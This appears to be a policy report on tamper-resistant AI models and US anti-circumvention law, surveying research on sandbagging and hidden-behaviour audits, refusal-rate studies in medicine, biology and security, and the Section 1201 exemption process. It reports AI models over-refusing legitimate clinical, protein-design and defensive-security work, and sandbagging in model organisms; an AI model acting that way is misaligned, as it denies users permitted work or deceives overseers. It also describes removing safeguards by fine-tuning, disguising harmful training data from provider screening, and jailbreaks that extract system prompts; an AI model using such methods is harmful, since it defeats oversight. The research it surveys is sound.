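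The team also needed a model without safeguards to write the sample conversations, so it used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Several members work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A university group without that connection would probably have to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used model organisms to study sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In a trial round, one team trained two of five open-weight models to underperform, and another team had 40 person-hours to work out which.

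Both studies use the model as a stand-in, so any reasonably capable open-weight model will do. As long as some developers release models that users can modify, making the newest one tamper-resistant hinders this kind of research fairly little. The main drawback is that a fault planted in an older, weaker model may behave differently from the same fault in a current one.

Other studies are about one particular model, so testing a substitute doesn't help. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to test for hidden tendencies. They train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a bad behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable parameters change, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the tendency still picks up the behaviour, while one without it needs more training or more parameters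 free to change.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five model organisms that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but restricted fine-tuning distinguished all five. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open-weight model that sometimes pretends to have run computer code. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this behaviour. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the numbers, the model reached 64% of the score it got when all of them could change. For two comparison behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

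A lock like SEAM would interfere with this test because it alters what the test measures, which is how readily a model learns a bad behaviour. If a locked model learned slowly, an auditor could not tell whether it had no hidden tendency or the lock was slowing it down. The test's practical value is still uncertain, since Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

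They suggest that providers could adapt their existing fine-tuning services for such audits, so that outsiders could run the test without holding the weights. But providers have reason to be careful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts how researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 harmful examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how to encode harmful training examples so that each looks innocent to the provider. Screening strict enough to catch such examples would presumably also reject the training data of someone building a deceptive model for research.

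A hosted model can also change, or have limits that its users do not know about. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make visible some hidden safeguards that restricted use of its model Claude Fable 5 for developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised for getting the balance wrong. While the safeguards were hidden, a researcher testing Fable 5 on such work could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

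No one knows how many safety researchers tamper resistance would hold back. More than 350 researchers and professionals signed an open letter saying that legal risk deters independent work, according to the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The signers assert a need but don't measure it. The obstacles listed in the filing, such as filters, rate limits and account bans, mostly affect the use of hosted models.

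### Doctors and biologists

Some models refuse medical questions far more often than others. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 soon after its release in June. The model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about published biomedical studies and 99.4% of rare-disease diagnosis cases. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of questions on any of the text tests.

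Most of the refused questions were neither hard nor obviously dangerous. Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing questions, mainly by refusing them, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. Many of the refused rare-disease cases were inherited metabolic disorders in children, which have no apparent connection to weapons.

Other tests have found almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four hosted models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, and no model refused anything in English. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to medical questions, some of them potentially hazardous.

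So for everyday clinical questions, heavy refusal looks like a problem with one product in its first weeks. Anthropic has since explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it could not yet reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. An update in August reduced biology blocks by about 85%.

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Okonkwo and colleagues found much higher figures. Both can be true, because most customers never ask about biology, and the few who ask about little else barely affect the average. Anthropic also designed the system to pass blocked questions to an older model, but Okonkwo and colleagues, who connected to the model through its programming interface, logged 1,945 refusals and no handovers.

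Biologists have a stronger complaint than doctors. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 61 routine research tasks from published papers. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software. The researchers also wrote 46 tasks with a real hazard hidden in the attached data, and most combinations refused these no more often than the routine ones. The researchers add that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some.

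Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model started the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The filter runs on the provider's servers and doesn't come with a downloaded model, so high refusal rates on hosted models are a good reason to download a model but a weak reason to modify it.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in protein design. On tasks involving harmless human proteins, 19 models refused 20.0% of the time on average, and Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused none of these tasks. But on 15 dangerous prompts that any careful model should refuse, each tried five times, each of these two models refused only once in 75 attempts. A laboratory can currently avoid refusals by choosing a model with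 almost no safeguards, a situation that safety locks are meant to end.

Developers could also reduce the need for users to modify models by making them refuse less. *BioTIER* (2026) argues for refusing a narrow band of dangerous biological content instead of whole fields. Rewording the question is less promising. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused rare-disease cases in plainer words, Fable 5 answered only 9.3% of them.

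The case for fine-tuning is stronger when a model lacks knowledge. Developers built clinical models such as Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and MedGemma by training general open-weight models further on medical material. But Okonkwo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which three general-purpose models beat two specialist clinical tools on exam questions and on real queries from doctors. That weakens the argument that medicine needs its own models for general knowledge. It does not apply to a hospital that wants to train a model on its own records or keep those records on site.

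The need to add missing knowledge to a model is clearer with models of DNA. When the Arc Institute and its partners built Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make misuse harder. As a result, the model is poor at predicting how such viruses behave. A vaccine group working on them would have to supply the missing data through further training, because prompting cannot make up for so large a gap. The refusal studies do not measure how many laboratories want to do this.

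The hospital laboratory's closest thing to a substitute is a hosted model with relaxed filters. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The company offers vetted biologists Mythos, a version with fewer restrictions. When it announced Mythos 5.1 in *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations had access. A laboratory with access could expect an answer about what makes a pathogen spread, but it still could not train the model on years of its own results. It would have to include those results with each question, or as many of them as would fit.

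Privacy may be a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic is introducing a system under which business customers keep stored data on cloud servers they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. That would satisfy some hospitals, but not those whose rules forbid sending patient data outside the hospital.

### Security teams

An analyst deciding which of fifty updates to install tonight needs to know which flaws an attacker can reach and what an exploit would do once it runs. Requests to a model for this kind of help often look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for common flaws, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in.

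Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was far higher for some of the most important work:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
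| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

These figures count vague or watered-down answers as refusals. That seems fair for a team under attack, but it makes the figures hard to compare with the biology results. The three models also date from 2024.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers make them too. Users can therefore reduce refusals a little by not saying that they are authorised. Changing the prompt helps less when an AI agent is working unsupervised, since the agent may not be able to rephrase a request that the model has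 refused.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it got from the testing firm Vals AI. Anthropic lets the model's successor, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities, and expects about 60% fewer security interventions per session in its programming tool. Requests to run penetration tests, write exploits or find flaws in compiled programs still go to the less capable Opus models.

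Vetted security teams can apply for fewer restrictions on several models, including the current Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams that are accepted get a stronger model than any they could download, so this probably meets their need better than fine-tuning would. Teams could also use a separate open-weight model instead. In the contest, Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

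Security teams therefore have plenty of evidence that hosted models refuse their requests, but much less that they need to change a model's weights. Campbell and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would have helped the students. A contest is also a poor guide to how often working defenders need a given kind of help, which is one of the things *A Content-Based Framework* recommends that developers estimate before deciding what to refuse.

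Campbell and colleagues make a good argument about fairness. Attackers can pick a model without safeguards or fine-tune the refusals away, while a bank's security team has to use approved products. Tamper resistance would reduce the attackers' advantage only if it stopped them too.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Training on even a small amount of harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Screening the data for harmful content does not prevent this, because there is none to find. According to the research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, school mathematics problems can be enough, and examples containing lists, bullet points or formulas tend to do the most damage.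 A company could easily have thousands of documents containing these features.

Training a model for medical use can make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, UltraMedical was safer, and the result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. Training on clinical questions probably makes models less likely to refuse because it rewards them for doing what they are asked. UltraMedical's result suggests that developers can avoid this, but the other results show that they can't assume they will.

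Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so the case for it is weaker where another method would work. A clinic that only wants its letters in a certain layout can describe the layout in a prompt and leave the safeguards intact. The risk of accidental damage also gives legitimate users a reason to want some kind of lock, since a hospital that trains a model on its own records does not want to lose the refusals that protect its patients. The study of robotic attendants recommends that developers of medical models make safety testing mandatory after fine-tuning, and a hospital can run such a test whether or not the model has a lock.

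## The US ban on breaking digital locks and how exemptions are granted

Some of these users will have to get past a digital lock that someone else controls, and US copyright law has a procedure for considering requests to do so. Section 1201, passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans breaking digital locks even for purposes that copyright law otherwise allows.

### What counts as breaking a lock

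A person violates Section 1201(a)(1) by circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A claim fails if any of these elements is missing.

The ban applies to digital locks on copyrighted works, such as films, books and computer programs. It does not cover a single encrypted temperature reading, because bare facts have no copyright. Manufacturers now put software in almost everything, so a law meant for films and music also affects people who repair tractors.

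A measure effectively controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access. A password on an e-book and the encryption on a DVD both fit this definition. The lock does not have to be strong. US courts treated DVD encryption as effective even after programs for breaking it had spread across the internet.

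Circumvention means decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling its digital lock, without the copyright owner's authority. Buying a disc does not by itself give the buyer that authority.

Copying is not part of the definition. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, a critical study of the exemption process, gives the example of a bootlegger who breaks a DVD's encryption and sells copies of the film. The bootlegger is liable both for the copies and for breaking the lock. A lecturer who breaks the same encryption to show a class a short clip may be liable only for breaking the lock, because showing the clip is normally fair use. The fair use doctrine allows some unlicensed uses for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research.

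Copyright owners can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. Wilful circumvention for profit is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

### The separate ban on tools

Section 1201(a)(2) bans making, importing, selling or giving away a product or service if its main purpose is to break an access lock, it has little other commercial use, or the supplier markets it for that purpose. Section 1201(b) applies the same ban to tools that break locks on copying. Section 1201 does not ban the act of breaking a copying lock, because ordinary copyright law already covers unlawful copying.

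The exemptions that the government grants every three years lift only the ban on the act of breaking a digital lock. The law gives the Librarian of Congress no power to exempt the tools used to do it, according to a footnote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026).

One exemption, for instance, lets owners of 3D printers break the locks that reject other companies' printing materials. An owner who can program is allowed to write and use the necessary code. But selling that code to a neighbour who has the same printer and the same exemption may still violate the tool ban. The exemption is therefore most useful to people with technical skill, because others need help that may be illegal to provide.

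### The permanent exceptions

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into Section 1201. Some are for libraries and law enforcement, but three others matter more to people who study or modify software.

The interoperability exception in Section 1201(f) lets someone who lawfully uses a program break its lock to find out how to make another program work with it. The other program must be an independent creation, the information must not already be readily available, and interoperability must be the sole purpose. Like the exceptions for encryption research and security testing, this one covers some tools for breaking locks. It does not cover someone who wants to repair the first program, study its behaviour or check it for faults.

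Section 1201(g) makes an exception for research into the weaknesses of encryption, but not for research into other kinds of flaws. Researchers must have obtained the encrypted work lawfully and must have tried to get permission first. Courts also consider whether they report their findings to the copyright owner and whether they have suitable training or employment, so a self-taught researcher has less protection than a professor who does the same work.

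Section 1201(j) allows security testing, but only with the authorisation of the owner or operator of the computer being tested. A consultant hired by a bank to test its network has that authorisation, but an independent researcher may struggle to get it, because the owner may not want anyone to look for flaws. Whether the exception applies also depends partly on what the researcher does with the results, which is hard to know before the work begins.

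In 2017, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider loosening the authorisation requirement for security testing. Meanwhile, researchers have relied on a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which is listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. That they keep renewing it suggests the permanent exceptions don't meet their needs.

### Whether circumvention must be linked to infringement

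Appeals courts disagree about whether breaking a digital lock is illegal when it has nothing to do with copyright infringement. The three best-known cases all concerned companies that supplied tools for breaking locks, but the ban on breaking locks uses the same main terms as the ban on supplying the tools.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control that got around software in Chamberlain's openers requiring a different code each time. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because customers who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, and Chamberlain could not show that the remote infringed its copyright or helped anyone else to do so. The judges worried that, under Chamberlain's reading of the law, any manufacturer could add a little copyrighted text and a trivial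 lock to a product, then use copyright law to block competing accessories.

*Lexmark v. Static Control*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in the same year, concerned a different part of the ban. Lexmark's printers checked a chip on each toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that passed the check. The court lifted an order against Static Control, in part because the check did not control access to the printer's program, which anyone who bought a printer could read straight from its memory. The check stopped people from using the printer with the wrong cartridge, and the court compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door is open. One judge, writing separately, would also have required proof that the supplier meant to help people pirate a work.

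In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit instead held that Section 1201(a) gives copyright owners a right against circumvention whether or not any infringement follows. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for the user. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect such programs and block them. The court held that players who used Glider broke Blizzard's terms of use but did not infringe its copyright. MDY was still liable because Glider got players past Warden to the live game on Blizzard's servers. But the court also held that Warden did not control access to the game code on a player's own disk, which the player could reach without passing Warden.

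*Chamberlain* better guards against manufacturers abusing the law, but *MDY* fits the statute's text better. The statute requires the government to exempt people whose noninfringing uses suffer under the ban, and those exemptions would be largely pointless if noninfringing circumvention were already legal. *MDY* is also binding on federal trial courts in California, where many software companies are based. The Federal Circuit heard *Chamberlain* only because the suit included patent claims, so its view of copyright law has less influence on other courts. So a careful user with a lawful purpose still has reason to want an exemption.

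### From petition to rule

The Copyright Office's 2026 notice sets out the procedure:

1. Anyone may file a petition. For a new exemption, the petitioner briefly describes the works, the devices or services, the purpose, the users and what stands in their way. Legal arguments come later.
2. The Office groups similar petitions into classes and publishes them with a list of questions. At this point it rejects only requests that the law could not allow.
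3. Three rounds of written comment follow. Supporters present their whole case, with evidence. Opponents then do the same, and in the last round supporters may reply but may not add new evidence.
4. The Office holds online public hearings on points that the comments left unclear, and may send participants written questions afterwards.
5. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department.
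6. The Register recommends exemptions and drafts their wording. The Librarian of Congress then adopts the final rule.

NTIA's advice is not binding. The agency recommended an exemption for repairing the full range of commercial and industrial equipment, but the Librarian declined to grant it in 2024, as Zambrano Ramos (2024) notes in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, an article for NTIA. The Register's recommendation carries far more weight. Weinberg found only one case in which a Librarian overruled it, a 2010 decision to let blind readers use text-to-speech software with locked e-books. Control of the Copyright Office is now a political issue, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to reorganise it in June 2026, as Mullin (2026) reported in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*.

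The previous proceeding took almost 17 months, from June 2023 to October 2024, and a petitioner who drops out partway is likely to lose. Weinberg describes a 2021 request from FloSports, a sports streaming company, to let people record live broadcasts. The company filed a petition with the information the Office had asked for but submitted nothing in the comment rounds. The Free Software Foundation filed a supporting comment with 230 individual signatures, but the Office still found the request not clear enough and did not investigate further on its own.

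### The test for an exemption

An applicant must show that the request concerns copyrighted works, that the intended use is probably not an infringement, and that the ban is hindering that use or is likely to do so within three years. The ban must also be the cause of the difficulty, so users do not need an exemption if they could do the same thing without breaking a lock or if something else is preventing them.

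The Register then weighs factors listed in the statute. These include the availability of copyrighted works, both in general and for archives and education, and the ban's effect on criticism, teaching, news reporting and research. The Register also considers how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value. The Librarian may consider other factors as well.

Applicants for an exemption must show that their case is more likely true than not, a standard known as preponderance of the evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2024). This is the usual standard in US civil lawsuits and is well below the one for criminal convictions. Opponents don't have to prove that an exemption would do harm.

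Several petitioners in the current proceeding want to copy DVDs and other discs they own, and their requests show how the test works. One of them, Jayden Milne, asks for the right to make a replacement when a disc came with a digital copy that has stopped working. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that the Office wants to know which locks are involved, whether people can legally watch the titles in some other way, why the copies would not infringe copyright, and whether allowing them would hurt sales.

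Milne has tried to anticipate the last two questions. Under his proposal, the replacement could not be of higher quality than the copy the buyer was promised, and the owner would have to destroy the replacement when selling the disc. But copying a whole film for convenience is not clearly fair use, and the Register has repeatedly declined to recommend similar exemptions.

Exemptions often come with detailed conditions. For example, universities may break locks to analyse large collections of books or films by computer, but they must take effective measures to stop the material from leaking. Open Casebook's *Week 11*, a chapter of a free law textbook, explains that a university can't send a copy of its collection to qualified outside researchers and can only let them use it through secure, credentialed access.

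### Renewal

Each exemption expires after three years. Until 2018, supporters had to prove their case again from the beginning. Since then, the Office has used a streamlined process in which a petitioner fills in a form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and signs a declaration that the facts and law behind it have not materially changed. Anyone with relevant personal knowledge can do this, including people who took no part in the original application.

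Renewal covers only the existing wording. Someone who wants a broader exemption has to file a separate petition for the extra part.

The Office recommends renewing an exemption unless it receives "meaningful opposition". Opponents have to supply evidence that the old record is no longer reliable, such as a new court decision or a new way of selling the works. Speculation and general objections do not count. If the opposition is meaningful, the exemption goes through the full procedure as though it were new.

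Most renewals now go through easily. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes asking the Office in August to renew the 3D-printer exemption. Nobody objected, and two months later the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

### The tenth proceeding

The tenth proceeding began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives the main dates:

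| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | The Office invites petitions |
| 24 August 2026 | Deadline for petitions |
| 28 September 2026 | Deadline for comments on renewals |
| 28 October 2026 | The Office publishes its notice of proposed rulemaking |
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline for supporters' comments and evidence |
| 22 February 2027 | Deadline for opponents' comments and evidence |
| 22 March 2027 | Deadline for replies |
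| October 2027 | Renewed exemptions begin a new three-year term |

Public hearings will take place in spring 2027.

The October notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, responds to 43 renewal petitions. The Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition and must go through the full procedure.

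The Copyright Office also received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026). The Office sorted these requests and the disputed medical exemption into ten classes, including captioning, video games, several kinds of repair, and removing smart television software that identifies what people watch. Commenters must file separately for each class and may submit up to 25 pages per filing, not counting evidence.

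The exemptions due for renewal include one for good-faith security research and one for nonprofit academic researchers who analyze books and films by computer. Gayed quotes the Office confirming that the second exemption lets researchers break locks to compile training data for AI models. It covers access to the books and films and does not permit researchers to modify an AI model.

### Criticisms and replies

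The main complaint is the burden on users. Weinberg, who has taken part since the 2010 cycle, counted 96 organisations, companies and individuals in the 2024 proceeding. They submitted more than 1,000 pages and attended three days of hearings, largely to get permission for things that copyright law already allows. Most supported exemptions and had no financial stake in the result, and many relied on free help from university law clinics. The opponents were mostly trade associations whose members had money at stake.

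The Copyright Office can investigate facts itself, but it has said that an exemption's supporters are usually in the best position to provide evidence. This is reasonable when the facts concern their own work, since a documentary maker knows better than any official why a low-quality recording of a television screen will not do. It is less convincing when an exemption would benefit millions of people slightly, and none of them has enough reason to spend a year on the case. Weinberg points out that the public goes unrepresented unless someone volunteers.

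Having to renew exemptions repeatedly adds to the burden. Documentary makers won an exemption for short film clips in 2010 but had to defend it against opponents in every cycle up to 2021. Weinberg counted over 1,200 pages of comments from more than 70 participants on that subject. The streamlined process has made renewal much easier, and the 3D-printer case suggests that repetition is a weaker objection than it used to be, but supporters still have to meet every deadline. In the 2024 cycle, 38 of 39 exemptions qualified for renewal, and the other lapsed because nobody asked to renew it.

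Only Congress can change the tool ban, so better administration can't solve the problem of tools. According to Zambrano Ramos, NTIA's main concerns include uncertainty about help from third parties, the narrowness of many exemptions, and the vagueness of key terms. NTIA believes that the process has nearly reached the limits of what the statute permits.

Supporters of the ban answer that copyright owners need protection against circumvention itself. Once pirated copies are circulating, an owner may have no practical way to trace them, but the supplier of a lock-breaking program is easier to find. This argument supports the ban on tools better than the ban on the act of circumvention. Weinberg found only 12 lawsuits closely connected with the act ban in the three years to October 2024, five of them filed by one maker of design software. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. The act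 ban may deter people who are never sued, but it seems to have added little in the cases that reached court. Weinberg's options for reform include abolishing it or tying it to infringement, which would make the *Chamberlain* view the law everywhere.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, has defended the process as flexible. In a talk that Tushnet (2026) summarised in *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act, Stanford Law School*, she conceded that parts of Section 1201 are outdated but said that the rulemaking draws on fair use and has produced new exceptions. The range of current exemptions supports her, since Congress would probably not have passed separate laws for 3D printers, film clips and commercial kitchen equipment.

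The exemption process can cover many subjects, but it is slow. Someone who missed the August 2026 deadline will probably have to wait until 2029 to apply and until October 2030 to get an exemption. By comparison, Mistral planned about three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights.

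## Whether a model's safety lock counts as a digital lock in law

In October 2024, at the end of the previous proceeding, the Register of Copyrights recommended against an exemption for people who test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. She thought the research was valuable and probably lawful, but refused mainly because she believed the researchers were not breaking digital locks as Section 1201 defines them, so an exemption would not help them. By the same reasoning, most safety locks on AI models fall outside Section 1201, though encrypted weights probably fall within it.

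### The 2024 petition

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss made the original request for permission to get around access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no wording for the exemption, filed nothing in the first round of comments and did not speak at the hearing.

The Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne and a group called OpenPolicy took up the case and made it much broader, arguing that researchers also needed to study sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined them in the reply round. The Council had first called this "alignment" research, but it adopted the academics' preferred term, "trustworthiness", which they considered more common and broader. Weiss endorsed the wider request.

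Supporters wanted a separate exemption because they doubted that the existing one for security research would protect them. For example, a researcher might manipulate a model into discriminating by race to show that it can happen. That is a serious fault, but a court might not consider it a security flaw.

The opponents who filed comments were a trade association for app developers, the organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition from the film, music, news and games industries. They complained that the exemption would apply to any device running an AI system. Manufacturers now put AI into televisions and disc players, so the disc licensors feared that people would use the exemption to access films. Opponents also thought it was too early to make rules for AI through copyright exemptions. Their best objection was that the researchers had not identified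 a lock they needed to break. The providers' terms of use stood in the researchers' way, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of the research. NTIA quotes the section's view, in its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, that independent testing will "likely be essential to ensuring the integrity and safety of AI systems". The Justice Department suggested clarifying the security exemption and considering how to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs, but it did not insist on particular wording. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in favour of research beyond security.

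NTIA recommended granting the exemption without the requirement in the Council's draft that researchers use a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. NTIA dropped this requirement because most of the researchers wanted to test hosted models without the provider's permission.

### Why the Register refused

The Register first narrowed the request to hosted generative AI, since nearly all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. She found no examples of research on devices with built-in AI. The evidence on open weights counted against an exemption. According to the main study the academics cited, independent testing concentrates on Meta's open models because researchers can run them without the risk of losing an account.

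She then accepted that the research probably did not infringe copyright. She wrote that even if a copyright owner had a claim, every part of the fair use test would favour the researchers. They use a program to produce information about its flaws, they study functional code and copy little of it, and their findings do not compete with the product.

The request failed because it did not show that Section 1201 caused the researchers' problems. Even if Section 1201 did not exist, a provider that dislikes a project could close the researcher's account, refuse to sell more usage or change the model halfway through the study. The academics conceded in their paper that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

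Supporters had offered two main examples of obstruction. In one, researchers were testing jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make a model do what it normally refuses to do. The Chinese company Baidu kept suspending their accounts on its chatbot, Ernie, so they ran only a small experiment on it. In the other, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen were studying whether Midjourney reproduces copyrighted images. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts and lost both, along with the subscription fees, but still finished the project. The Register found some evidence of difficulty, but no sign that Section 1201 had caused it.

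She also examined each obstacle to see whether it was a digital lock in the legal sense:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a textbook access control because the user has to supply a password. But a banned researcher who opens a new account supplies a valid one. Most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials, even without authorisation, is not circumvention. Hacking the login system could be.
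- **Rate limits.** These cap the number of requests a user may send in a given time. They require the user to wait, whereas the statute describes a measure that requires the user to apply some information or process. A researcher who programs longer pauses between requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it.
- **Safeguards.** The Register considered filters, hidden instructions that a provider adds to the user's prompt, and safety training. None of them requires a key or its equivalent, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. The system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, and the safeguard is still intact afterwards.

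The academics had briefly mentioned fine-tuning as another way around safeguards. The Register doubted that this would violate Section 1201 either. She wrote that safety training was unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because research had shown that harmless fine-tuning could accidentally weaken it.

She also worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

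The refusal gave researchers part of what they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to say plainly if it did not regard these measures as locks under Section 1201, and the Register more or less said that they were not. Her opinion is useful to researchers with cautious lawyers, but it does not bind a court, and she tied many of her findings to the limited evidence before her.

### Where NTIA disagreed

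NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. It argued that if opening a new account after a ban were circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users would become federal cases, and possibly criminal ones.

The two agencies disagreed about some jailbreaks. Copyright may protect a system prompt, a provider's hidden instructions to a model, because somebody wrote it. Providers often train the model not to reveal this text. NTIA thinks a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak prompt has circumvented a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

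That argument is plausible for system prompts because the safeguard protects a particular text. It is hard to extend to the refusals that matter most for safety. A refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen withholds facts and methods, which copyright does not protect. So even if NTIA is right about system prompts, most attempts to get past a model's refusals do not seem to violate Section 1201.

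NTIA and the Register also disagreed about how much proof of deterrence to require. NTIA credited the academics' statements that legal uncertainty discourages research. It pointed out that breaking a user agreement may have much milder consequences than violating Section 1201, so a researcher might accept the first risk but not the second. The Register wanted something more concrete than general statements, though she did not require a threatened lawsuit. That standard is hard to meet because few people publish accounts of studies they decided not to do. Still, the record contained many studies of hosted models that had gone ahead. The team that had trouble with Ernie reported no incidents when testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

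As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some of this research, arguing that a biased or harmful output is a security flaw. The Register declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and because it requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's authorisation, which testers of hosted models generally lack. She would still have had "significant reservations" about allowing circumvention on other people's servers, partly because computing each answer costs the provider money.

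The Register invited researchers to return in the next proceeding if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering them. That proceeding is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's web page about it names only one of the ten proposed classes, Class 8, on breaking software locks to make repairs, and does not show whether any of the ten covers AI models. Judging by the refusal in 2024, a petition on AI research would do better if it concerned a lock that needs a key and described a specific project that researchers had given up because of the ban.

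### Whether weights have copyright

The Register noted that nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models. The question matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a person who downloads the weights has access to them.

One obstacle is that copyright requires a human author. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that a federal appeals court upheld this requirement in 2025. That case was about a picture made by an AI system, and applying the ruling to model weights is a further step. A training program, rather than a person, set the value of each of Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights.

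A developer could reply that people chose the training text, the model's design and the many settings of the training run. Photographers own copyright in their pictures even though a machine records the image. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while no engineer could predict the value of a particular weight. The cost of training does not help the developer either. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn copyright. Another objection is that weights are valuable for what they do, and copyright does not cover methods or systems.

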